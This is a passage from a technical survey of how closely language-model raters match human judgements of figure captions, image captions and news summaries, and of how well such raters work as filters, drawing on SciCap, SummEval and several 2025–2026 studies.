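GPT-4's advantage at spotting poor captions is 0.10 in the main zero-shot test and 0.06 (0.460 against 0.396) in the separate comparison of inputs, where GPT-4 also had all the paragraphs. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap. The gap also depends on the method. It disappears for GPT-3.5 with examples and reverses when GPT-4 works through questions.

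The mix of captions may partly explain GPT-4's high score for spotting poor captions. Three of the six captions for each chart came from methods that never read the paragraphs, and one of those was a template that names the axes. If these captions filled most of the bottom places, the score partly reflects GPT-4's ability to tell a template from a summary. A breakdown by type of caption would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one. Without the paragraphs, GPT-4 could hardly spot the poor captions, so most of them can't have been obvious gibberish. They may still have been easy to spot next to the paragraphs, because a caption that only names the axes leaves out nearly everything the paragraphs say.

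Another possible cause is that people disagree more about which caption is best than about which is worst. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Caption Generation in Scientific Documents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), three computer vision experts chose the best and worst machine-written captions for each of 91 figures. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.154 for the best caption and 0.382 for the worst. If the PhD students' top rankings were similarly noisy, any rater, however good, would correlate less well with them. That would still be good for a filter, because the captions it has to throw out would be the clearest cases.

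A ranking also doesn't show which captions are acceptable. One caption must rank sixth even if all six are good, and a bad caption can rank first if the other five are worse. The 0.492 therefore can't be converted into a retention rate or a false-pass rate. Hsu and colleagues also didn't test GPT-4 as a filter by having people check what it kept and discarded.

Second, "poor" in this study means unhelpful rather than false. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prioritise checking a caption's accuracy and may give high ratings to inaccurate captions. The rater also couldn't see the chart. If a caption says that the blue line rises when it actually falls, and the paragraphs in the prompt don't discuss that line, the rater can't detect the mistake.

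### The same rater as a working filter

The SciCap team soon used the rater to discard captions for a public caption-writing competition it ran in 2023 (Hsu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Multimodal Models Solve Caption Generation for Scientific Figures?*). The organisers wanted a subset of the test data with only high-quality captions by the papers' authors. They took 1,000 random figures, had GPT-4 score the captions from 1 to 6 with the SciCap-Eval method, and discarded every caption below 5. They then read the remaining 769 themselves and accepted 460.

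GPT-4 passed 309 captions that the organisers rejected. Even if all 231 captions it discarded were bad, it let through 309 of 540 bad captions, so f was at least 0.57. The paper doesn't report a check of the discards, so s is unknown. If 50 of them were good, s would be 0.90 and f 0.63, and if 100 were good, s would be 0.82 and f 0.70. The organisers may have been strict, since they were choosing model captions for a competition and probably turned down some adequate ones. Still, the filter saved them less than a quarter of the reading, and they rejected about 40% of what they did read.

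A cut-off of 5 out of 6 looks strict, but most captions clear it. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also saw the figures, score 3,000 captions from scientific papers on the same scale:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of captions | 5.2% | 10.1% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 48.6% | 27.1% |

A cut-off of 5 keeps 76% of these captions, close to the 77% kept in the competition. Lowering it to 3 would add only 9 percentage points, and raising it to 6 would cut the kept share to 27%. No cut-off keeps a share between 27% and 76%, because nearly half the captions score 5. People seem to be less generous. According to Huang and colleagues, PhD students in an earlier SciCap study rated more than half of author-written captions as unhelpful. That study used a small sample of papers, so the comparison is rough.

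Kim and colleagues built a cheaper filter by training LLaVA, an open model that can read images, to imitate GPT-4o's scores. They used it to score their whole training set of captions and kept those that scored 5 or 6. They also removed some captions by simple rules, such as those longer than 100 words. On 200 captions, LLaVA's scores agreed with GPT-4o's at a tau of 0.55. How well LLaVA agreed with people is unknown, and its errors add to GPT-4o's disagreements with reviewers.

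Training on the filtered captions seemed to help. One small captioning model's average score rose from 4.61 to 4.91 out of 6, and another's from 4.58 to 4.91. But these scores come from the same kind of rater that selected the training data, so they may show only that the models learned to write captions that this kind of rater scores highly. The human evaluations don't show whether filtering helped either, because every baseline model in them had also trained on filtered captions. Three professional editors ranked the full system's long captions well above the author-written ones (average rank 1.27 against 2.84). However, GPT-4o had written 89% of the captions that the system selected, and Kim and colleagues hadn't trained GPT-4o on the filtered data. They had only included ten high-scoring examples in its prompt.

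The captions have also changed since 2023. SciCap-Eval deliberately left out captions written by large language models. Huang and colleagues point out that this avoided the risk of a model favouring its own writing. However, the study therefore doesn't cover the captions that people now generate in bulk. In the competition paper, three editors preferred the captions of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, to those of every other system and to the authors' original captions. Captions from a strong model include few templates and little gibberish, so the bad ones are harder to find.

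Experts also struggle to agree on such captions. For the 2024 competition, three editors ranked captions for 200 figures, and the organisers included only figures with a model rating of at least 4. The editors agreed with each other at a tau of 0.36 for long captions and 0.11 for short ones. When agreement is as low as 0.11, even an excellent rater would look close to random compared with a single editor, so we can hardly measure how good a rater is. After running three of these competitions, Huang and colleagues write that "we still understand very little" about measuring caption quality reliably at scale. They add that many captioning projects, including their own, didn't fully check captions against the images.

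### Captions for photographs and other images

More recent work uses vision-language models, which take an image and text together, so the rater can compare the caption with the picture. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured how far a person's score could be from the model's. Their method, *conformal prediction*, uses texts with both model and human scores to measure how far off the model tends to be. It then builds an interval around each new prediction that is wide enough to contain the human score 90% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 5, an interval of width 4 covers every possible score, so it is useless.

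Two of the benchmarks below are sets of answers to questions about images, and the first is a set of short captions. The rater in all cases is LLaVA-Critic, a small open model that its developers trained specifically to evaluate:

| Benchmark | Pearson correlation with people | Interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Short captions (Polaris) | 0.906 | 0.68 |
| Answers about everyday photos (COCO) | 0.362 | 2.43 |
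| Answers about charts (ChartQA) | 0.507 | 3.08 |
| All 14 question-answering tasks together | 0.402 | 3.05 |

The chart result bears most directly on scientific captions. With an interval about three points wide, an answer with a predicted score of 3 could have a human score anywhere from about 1.5 to 4.5. Almost any cut-off falls inside that interval, and moving the cut-off can't reduce the scatter. Kumar and colleagues see ChartQA as a case where the rater ranks answers well but can't score them reliably, because the task had the highest correlation of the 14 and one of the widest intervals. But 0.507 is only a moderate correlation. Knowing the rater's score would reduce the typical error in guessing the human score by about 14%, so we should expect wide intervals, and the ranking isn't very good either. Part of the width is noise in the human scores, since only one person scored each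 answer.

The results for short captions look far better. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a clearly defined task and to human scores that average several people's judgements. The mix of captions probably matters too. LLaVA-Critic gave the exact human score for 99.6% of the captions that people scored 1, but for no more than 64.2% of those at any other score. Its overall accuracy was 80.9%, so at least 47% of the captions must have had a human score of 1. Much of the 0.906 therefore comes from separating very bad captions from the rest.

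This is the same asymmetry as in SciCap-Eval, in a stronger form. Captions that people scored 1 almost always got a 1, but only 27.8% of those that people scored 5 got a 5, and most of the others got a 4. Suppose a filter kept every caption with a rating of 3 or more:

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of captions kept | 0.3% | 12.9% | 68.1% | 94.4% | 97.3% |

If the reviewers accept only captions that they would score 4 or 5, this filter removes very few good captions and nearly all the terrible ones. Most of the captions it wrongly passes are middling.

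These results depend heavily on the rater. Phi-4, a general-purpose model with about twice as many parameters as LLaVA-Critic, reached a correlation of only 0.128 on a sample of the same captions. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training for evaluation matters more than size. LLaVA-Critic was also worse at spotting bad text on other tasks. On the 14 question-answering tasks, it gave a 4 or 5 to 37% of the answers that people had scored 1. Phi-4 did so for 47% and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, for 17%. All three raters scored bad answers too high on average and the best answers too low. A rater that caught bad captions on one benchmark should therefore be checked again on the captions it will screen.

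Long captions are harder to rate because they contain more claims. Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025), in *VELA*, collected 32,246 human judgements of captions that ran to more than 100 words on average and came from ten models. People scored three qualities separately: how much of the image's detail a caption covers (descriptiveness), whether what it says matches the image (relevance) and how well it reads (fluency). The study then compared zero-shot GPT-4o with individual people who rated the same captions, measuring both against the collected human scores with a variant of Kendall's tau:

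| | GPT-4o, first test set | A person, first test set | GPT-4o, second test set | A person, second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 0.541 | 0.561 | 0.436 | 0.489 |
| Relevance | 0.368 | 0.466 | 0.373 | 0.526 |
| Fluency | 0.209 | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.244 |

GPT-4o's ratings matched human judgement almost as well as a single person's did on descriptiveness and fluency, but clearly less well on relevance, which covers errors such as invented objects and wrong colours. The human figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its main table. The text gives 0.410 for relevance on the first test set, so the gap there may be as small as 0.04. On the second test set, the gap is at least 0.13 whichever figures are used.

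Matsuda and colleagues also show captions that GPT-4o overrated. One described a bench and two parked cars that weren't in the picture. People gave it 0.47 out of 1 for relevance, and GPT-4o gave it 0.9. Another repeated itself. People gave it 0.5 for fluency, and GPT-4o gave it a perfect 1.0. Matsuda and colleagues picked these examples to show their method at its best, so we can't tell how common such errors are. But the errors are in the same direction as the limitation in SciCap-Eval, that a fluent caption with false details can get a high score.

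Showing GPT-4o a human-written caption for the same image didn't help it catch these errors. Its agreement with people on relevance fell from 0.368 to 0.262 on the first test set and from 0.373 to 0.304 on the second. Training on the collected human judgements did help. VELA, a trained rater that combines a small language model with an image-matching model, reached 0.400 and 0.523 on relevance. It also takes about a quarter of a second per caption, compared with nearly two seconds for GPT-4o. For a few thousand captions, collecting enough human labels to train such a rater would probably cost more than the screening saves.

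Agreement is weakest when all the captions come from strong models. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to grade captions while training another model to write them. The grader sees the image, the caption and a reference caption, and it scores correctness, completeness and writing from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the grader on 500 images, each captioned by five strong models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model listed facts that each caption missed or got wrong, human annotators confirmed or rejected each item, and the results gave a human ranking of the five captions.

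For each pair of captioning models, Lu and colleagues counted how often the grader and the human ranking agreed on the better caption. Agreement averaged 61.1% and ranged from 49.3% to 71.7%. The chance level is somewhat above 50% because the count treats ties as agreement. If there were no ties, 61.1% would correspond to a tau of about 0.22, roughly half of what GPT-4 reached on the mixed captions of SciCap-Eval. Agreement was lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro against Seed 2.0 Pro, two models that people also ranked almost equally.

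The grader also overrated the model that had trained on its scores, giving that model's captions an average rank of 1.46 out of 5, while people gave them 2.27. A filter could have the same problem if its owner has already used the rater to train or select the model that writes the captions. The captions would then tend to contain whatever the rater rewards, and a high score would be weaker evidence that a person would accept them.

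## How well do models' ratings of summaries match human judgement, and whose?

A mid-sized open model's scores for short news summaries correlate with experts' ratings at about 0.55 and with crowd workers' ratings of the same summaries at about 0.04. How reliable a filter looks therefore depends on who reviews the texts it keeps. Most of the evidence comes from SummEval, because few other datasets include separate ratings from two groups of people.

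### The SummEval ratings

Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) built *SummEval* to compare summarising programs and the automatic metrics that score them. The human-rated part covers 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Sixteen programs each summarised every article, and eight people rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- *Coherence*: the sentences build on one another and form a whole.
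- *Consistency*: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- *Fluency*: the individual sentences are grammatical and properly formatted.
- *Relevance*: the summary keeps the important content and little else.

Three of the eight people were experts with a background in summarisation research. The other five were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The crowd workers were native English speakers who had passed a screening, and they earned about $12 an hour on average. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Fabbri and Kryściński found a correlation close to 0 between the two groups' average scores. They then used only the experts' ratings, as most later studies have done.

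One of the rated summaries shows what the programs of that time produced. The article is about Paul Merson, a television pundit who criticised the footballer Andros Townsend after Tottenham brought Townsend on with seven minutes left in a match. According to the summary, Merson came on and Townsend scored "the tottenham midfielder" in the 89th minute. It ends with an invitation to click for Arsenal news. All three experts gave it 1 for consistency, but 4, 2 and 3 for fluency. Current models rarely make mistakes this obvious, so a rater that does well on SummEval may do worse on current summaries.

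### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 rate the SummEval summaries on all four criteria in a single reply. These are the Spearman correlations with the experts' averages, at the text level (among the 16 summaries of each article) and at the system level:

| | GPT-3.5, text level | GPT-3.5, system level | Single experts, text level |
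|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.561 | 0.832 | 0.79 to 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.435 | 0.833 | 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Fluency | 0.419 | 0.889 | 0.61 to 0.85 |
| Relevance | 0.433 | 0.901 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

The experts' figures are somewhat too high because each expert's own scores are part of the average. Even allowing for this, GPT-3.5 was clearly behind them on single summaries. It looked much better at the system level, where it beat one of the experts on fluency (0.889 against 0.843). Only the text-level figures matter for a filter, because it judges summaries one at a time.

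The system-level figures also depended heavily on the prompt. When Gao and colleagues added the original annotators' definitions and step-by-step instructions, the system-level correlation fell from 0.833 to −0.149 for consistency and from 0.901 to −0.079 for relevance. The text-level correlations fell only to 0.338 and 0.396. The system-level drop is hard to explain, because the text-level figures also compare the 16 programs with one another, yet stayed positive. Since each system-level figure correlates only 16 averages, a high figure with one prompt is weak evidence that another prompt will also produce a high one.

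GPT-3.5 didn't outperform older metrics on every dataset either. On Newsroom, a second set of rated news summaries, its text-level correlations with human ratings were between 0.48 and 0.52, while the best version of BARTScore, a 2021 metric, reached 0.60 to 0.68.

GPT-4 did better on SummEval, with an average correlation of 0.51 in *G-EVAL*. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the older metrics. But the quality of the ratings varied with the criterion and with which model had written the summaries, and they warned that the ratings could mislead as summarising models improved. If a filter screens summaries from several models, a cut-off that suits one model's summaries may therefore be too strict or too lenient for another's.

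### The same scores against two groups of people

Narayanan scored the 1,600 summaries with six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 and compared each set of scores with the experts' averages and with the crowd workers' averages. Only the human ratings differed between the two comparisons. These are the Pearson correlations for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters:

| | Rater and experts | One expert and the other two | Rater and crowd | One crowd worker and the other four | Experts and crowd |
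|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.568 | 0.722 | 0.030 | 0.627 | 0.040 |
| Consistency | 0.605 | 0.934 | 0.025 | 0.628 | 0.006 |
| Fluency | 0.433 | 0.794 | 0.028 | 0.618 | 0.052 |
| Relevance | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.073 | 0.613 | 0.072 |

The rater looks decent in the first column and useless in the third. A weak model can't explain the gap, because the three experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (32 billion), the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.133 to 0.550, while the average correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.019 and 0.053.

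The crowd's ratings weren't random, since one crowd worker's scores correlated with those of the other four at over 0.6 on every criterion. Narayanan split the variation in scores by source to find out what the workers were responding to. The program that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% expected by chance. The crowd workers were apparently responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common, such as its topic, but Narayanan doesn't identify what it was.

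This also explains a finding that seems to contradict the table. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) reports that SummEval's experts agree with one another on relevance far more than its crowd workers do, and concludes that only experts are suitable. That comparison uses each system's average scores. When crowd scores barely depend on which system wrote the summary, those averages are mostly noise, so one worker's averages won't match another's. On single summaries, the crowd workers agreed on relevance slightly better than the experts did (0.613 against 0.595).

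Narayanan tested several other explanations. Crowd workers tend to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria, so their scores might reflect overall quality. But their overall scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.068. Summary length doesn't explain the crowd's ratings either. The difference could come from the people or from the procedure, because only the experts had a second round in which they saw their colleagues' scores. The data don't show that either group is right.

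### Why correcting for noise misses the problem

Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the human ratings by dividing it by the stricter human ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach. For coherence, that ceiling is 0.89 for the experts and 0.91 for the crowd. The correction raises the model's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and leaves its correlation with the crowd at 0.03.

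The crowd figure barely changes because the crowd's average is already reliable. Reliability measures whether panel members agree with each other, and they can agree on something other than what the researcher wanted to measure. High reliability would therefore reassure a filter's owner whether or not the panel judged what the researcher intended.

A filter's usefulness depends heavily on this correlation. Suppose reviewers would accept 40% of the summaries and the filter keeps the top half. If the model's and reviewers' scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.55 gives a retention of good outputs (s) of about 0.72 and a false-pass rate (f) of about 0.35. With a correlation of 0.04, s is 0.52 and f is 0.49. The filter then discards almost half of the summaries reviewers would have accepted and barely changes the proportion of acceptable ones, and no other cut-off would fix this.

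The human ratings used to test a model should come from the same kind of people, following the same procedure, as those who will review the filtered texts. Published figures are a poor substitute because they rarely allow this check. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found that only SummEval has two identifiable groups who rated the same texts, along with the other information the comparison needs.

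### Which summaries are hard to rate?

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found another sign of the split between experts and crowd. They had 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rate every SummEval summary. They then fitted a statistical model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, separately to the human and the machine ratings. It treats a score as the result of four influences:

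log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

The left side is the log odds that a summary gets a score of c + 1 rather than c. θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the strictness of the rater, δ the strictness of the criterion, and τ(c) the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Fitting the model gives one quality estimate per summary, adjusted for differences in strictness.

The Spearman correlation between human and machine estimates of quality was 0.371 when the human panel included all eight people. It rose to 0.408 when only the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters were included, and to 0.688 when those seven were compared with the three experts alone. The 0.688 is higher than the correlations for single models in Narayanan's study, partly because pooling seven models and four criteria averages out noise. The correlation should be lower for a filter that uses one score from one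 model.

Cong and colleagues also asked whether people and language models find the same summaries difficult to rate. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the actual scores were from those predicted by the fitted statistical model. A large distance usually means that the panel disagreed in ways that the summary's quality and the raters' strictness can't explain. The distances for the human and machine panels were almost uncorrelated (Spearman 0.089), and the correlation was 0.092 when they compared only the experts with the larger models.

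The mismatch was clearest for consistency, where 74.7% of summaries were harder than the median for models, compared with 50.8% for people. The pattern reversed for coherence, at 34.8% for models and 57.3% for people. "Hard" here means that a summary's scores were unexpected, not necessarily wrong, but the results suggest that small models are least steady when they check facts.

A pipeline could send the cases that are easy for people and hard for models straight to reviewers if it could recognise them. Cong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find these cases from properties of the texts. Given one such case and one other, it picked the right one 63% of the time (chance is 50%). For consistency, the most useful properties included the number of digits, negations and sentences in a summary. Digits and negations are plausible indicators because small factual errors tend to involve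 them. However, a classifier this weak would miss many of the cases.

### Do models know more than their scores show?

An inaccurate score can mean that the model missed a problem, or that it detected the problem but converted its assessment badly into a number. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tried to distinguish these two cases. They had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models of about 27 billion parameters, score the SummEval summaries, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave each score. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate this activity into features. For each criterion, they picked the 42 to 87 features most associated with high or low expert ratings and trained a simple predictor, or *probe*, on them.

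The probes learned from 1,280 summaries with expert ratings. The table shows agreement with the median expert rating on the other 320, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column is the agreement of a single expert with the other two, over all 1,600 summaries:

| | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
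| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 | 0.749 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 | 0.416 |

The probes beat the models' own scores in seven of eight cases, although the gains for relevance are within noise. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on over a thousand expert ratings, while the models' scores are zero-shot. To check how much this mattered, Haldar and colleagues trained another predictor on the same ratings but gave it only the probabilities the model assigned to the scores 1 to 5. For fluency, this raised alpha from −0.419 to 0.380 for Gemma and from −0.106 to 0.392 for Qwen, so most of the improvement came from learning how the experts used the scale. The internal features added about 0.2 more to alpha.

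The negative values for fluency would mislead someone setting up a filter. The median expert score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 25%, and both were usually too harsh. Part of the reason may be that the prompt told them to look for capitalisation errors, while SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. The models' unrounded scores still put the summaries in a somewhat sensible order, with a tau-b of 0.251 for Gemma and 0.299 for Qwen. A filter's owner who takes the scale's labels at face value and sets the cut-off at 5 will discard most of the summaries that the experts considered perfect. A lower cut-off would help with the harshness, but the ordering would still be weak.

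Haldar and colleagues present the probes as a way to diagnose a rater. The probes are impractical for most filters because they need an open model, a matching sparse autoencoder and many expert labels. Summaries of the same article also appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probes may do worse on new articles.

### Summaries written by current models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested raters on much stronger summaries. Its 1,820 source texts were Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles, scientific talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Each text had six summaries, one by a person and one each by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Three crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the six.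 The five models did the same. The main results leave out each model's ratings of its own summaries, since a model may favour its own text.

The crowd workers and the model raters both rated the human-written summaries higher on content. The crowd workers scored them 0.17 to 0.51 points above the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness. The two groups disagreed on form. The crowd workers rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude 0.13 to 0.25 points more coherent than the human-written ones, while the model raters rated GPT-5.4's about equal to the human-written ones.

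Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also measured the agreement directly. Averaged over the five raters, it looks like this:

| | Pairs of summaries in the same order as people | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 81% | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 78% | 0.71 |
| Coherence | 75% | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 74% | 0.66 |

Percentage agreement is higher on content than on form, but tau is slightly higher for coherence than for faithfulness, so the difference is small. Both measures are far higher than they were for SummEval's crowd workers.

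The choice of crowd workers probably explains much of this. To take part, a person had to rate 20 texts that an expert had already rated and reach a correlation of at least 0.65 with the expert on every criterion. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. The researchers also removed anyone who later drifted too far from the other workers. The study had selected workers who scored like experts, so we should expect them to agree closely with a model. Someone who hires reviewers without such a test can't assume they will agree as closely.

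The human-written summaries also make the ranking easier. Six summaries form 15 pairs, and five of these include the human one. If people always put the human summary first, a rater that did the same and guessed on the other ten pairs would get 67% right. People didn't always prefer it, so the real advantage is smaller. But a filter usually screens only machine-written texts, so its agreement with people may be lower than the figures in the table.

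### One false sentence in a fluent summary

A summary can be fluent, coherent and relevant but still contain a false statement. This is easy to miss in an overall score on a coarse scale, because one error may lower the score by only a point. It can be missed even on a scale that rates only consistency. In the prompt that Haldar and colleagues used, a summary with one clear factual error gets 3 out of 5, so it would pass a cut-off of 3.

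Model raters are also well behind experts on consistency. In Narayanan's table, the model's correlation with the experts on relevance was as high as a single expert's, but on consistency it was 0.605 against 0.934. The experts' second round of rating helped raise their figure, but using a larger model didn't close the gap, since the 7-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.637. SummEval is also a limited test of this skill, because the experts gave about 90% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which leaves only around 160 clearly unfaithful ones.

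A model can also judge a summary one sentence at a time. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether an article supported a given sentence, its yes/no answers matched the human labels for 84.9% of sentences from one set of news summaries and 75.7% from a more heavily reworded set.

Human labels may be too lenient. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence is, but most benchmarks collect a single label for the whole summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this strict definition. They had five open models label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then took both the minimum and the mean of each summary's labels. The minimum matches the strict definition, so a summary with the labels 1, 1 and 0 gets 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary gets 0.67. If people apply the strict definition, their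 labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

The models' mistakes complicate this test. One wrongly flagged sentence turns the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only a little, so a noisy rater could make the mean look better even if people were strict. Zhang and colleagues therefore worked out how many mistakes the test could tolerate and checked 492 sentences by hand. All five models stayed within the limit. The first two columns of results below are for the largest model, Qwen3-32B:

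| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences that proved unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean fitted the human labels better for all five models. On the other two benchmarks, it fitted better for only three of the five, and the differences were small. The last two columns give more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence, and had a person check up to 25 per benchmark. Most of the flagged sentences did contain errors, but the samples are small and only one person checked them.

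These errors distort any test of a filter. If the reviewers overlook a false sentence in a summary and accept it, but the rater catches the error and gives a low score, the test counts this as a wrong discard. A careful rater can therefore appear to retain fewer good outputs than a careless one. When a rater and the reviewers disagree about faithfulness, someone should check the disputed sentence against the source before blaming the rater.

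Applying the strict rule automatically rejects some faithful summaries, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each sentence. If a rater wrongly flags 10% of sound sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 29% of fully faithful summaries of the length in AggreFact-CNN (about three sentences) and 59% of those of the length in DiverSumm (between eight and nine). A filter that discards every flagged summary would lose all of these. It would lose far fewer if it instead passed them to reviewers with the suspect sentences marked.

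Whoever runs the filter must also decide what counts as unfaithful. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checking methods on their summaries. When the methods checked against the source text alone, the human-written summaries of research papers scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. People who explain science to the public add true background that isn't in the paper, and the methods counted it as unsupported. When the methods could also search the web, the human summaries' scores recovered. A rater told to reject anything the source doesn't state will also reject such summaries, so the prompt should match the rule that the reviewers follow.

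## Which good outputs are discarded, and which bad ones get through?

Five research teams have had people check both the texts that a language-model filter kept and those it discarded. Between 85% and 100% of the kept texts were good, but in four of the five projects, more than a third of the discarded texts were good too.

### A filter for search questions

Cho and Lee's search-benchmark pipeline filters at two stages. It breaks financial reports, patents and laws into single facts, and GPT-5 Nano removes the facts that are incomplete, trivial or only describe the document. GPT-5 then combines some of the remaining facts into questions, and GPT-5 Nano puts each question through five yes/no checks. The pipeline discards a question unless it makes sense without the document, doesn't reveal its answer, requires exactly the chosen facts, is clear and has a single answer.

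Eight researchers then judged 240 texts from each stage, half of which the rater had passed and half of which it had rejected:

| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the rater, but good | 51 of 120 (43%) | 59 of 120 (49%) |
| Passed by the rater, but bad | 8 of 120 (7%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |

Only one researcher judged most of these texts, so some of the "good" rejects may have flaws that the rater caught and the researcher missed. Even so, the rater was clearly too strict. This is probably partly because the filter rejects any text that fails even one of the five checks, so false alarms add up. If each check independently rejected 10% of good questions, the filter would lose 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵).

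The table's percentages are sound estimates for each pile, but figures that combine the piles don't hold for the whole pool, because the sample is half passes and half rejects. For example, Cho and Lee report that only 4.2% of the 480 texts (20) were false passes, but that total includes 240 rejects, which can't be false passes. Among the 240 texts the rater passed, the share was 8.3%.

Weighting the piles by the keep rate q gives s and f for the whole pool. For the question filter, 90% of kept questions and 49% of discarded ones were good, so

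s = 0.90q / (0.90q + 0.49(1 − q))

and the same calculation with the bad questions gives f:

| Keep rate (q) | Retention of good questions (s) | False-pass rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The paper's recall of 83.6% corresponds to the middle row, where the filter catches 84% of bad questions. If the filter kept 80% of all questions, it would catch only 56% of the bad ones. Anyone running a filter can read q from its logs and make this correction at no extra cost.

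### Other filters that people have checked

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) avoided the problem by sampling before the filter ran. They were building test data for models that grade customer-service agents. An agent does the same task twice, under instructions to behave well, adequately or badly on one criterion, such as friendliness. This gives two transcripts and a label for which one should be better. The label can be wrong because agents don't always behave as instructed, so two rater models compare the transcripts in turn, and the pipeline discards the pair if either rater disagrees with the label.

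Six people, three per pair, judged 150 unfiltered pairs. The paper's percentages translate into these counts:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 110 | 40 | 73.3% |
| After the first rater | 96 | 18 | 84.2% |
| After both raters | 88 | 16 | 84.6% |

Overall, s is 0.80 and f is 0.40. The first rater removed 22 wrong labels and 14 right ones, so 38.9% of the labels it rejected were right. The second removed two wrong labels and eight right ones. Ten pairs are too few to judge the second rater, but they show that an extra filter can discard good texts while removing few bad ones.

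The GPT-4o filter in *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) did much better. The paper studies how varied AI-generated images are, and the filter selected captions from LAION, a large web collection, that mention an object without revealing a certain property. If the property is a cookie's shape, "a cookie on a table" qualifies, but "cookie cutter" isn't about a cookie and "chocolate chip cookie" implies that it is round. Three crowd workers checked each of 1,000 captions, 500 that met the criteria and 500 that didn't. The paper reports a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 85.8%. Those figures fit a sample of 500 captions the filter kept, 477 of them good, and 500 it discarded, 79 of them good. If so, the recall is another figure that holds only for a balanced sample. The task was also narrower than judging quality, GPT-4o had worked examples in its prompt, and the captions already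 existed on the web.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (September 2026), Richardson, Anderson and colleagues used a program to turn knowledge-base entries into test items such as "A golden retriever is a dog". A small OpenAI model then checked each item for grammar, ambiguity, obscurity and truth, and kept only those that passed all four checks. Two annotators judged 50 unfiltered items from each of five sets. By either annotator's judgement, at least 88% of the items the model kept were good. But retention varied across the sets. The model accepted fewer items than the people did on four of the five sets, and on one set it kept only about half of the items that both people accepted.

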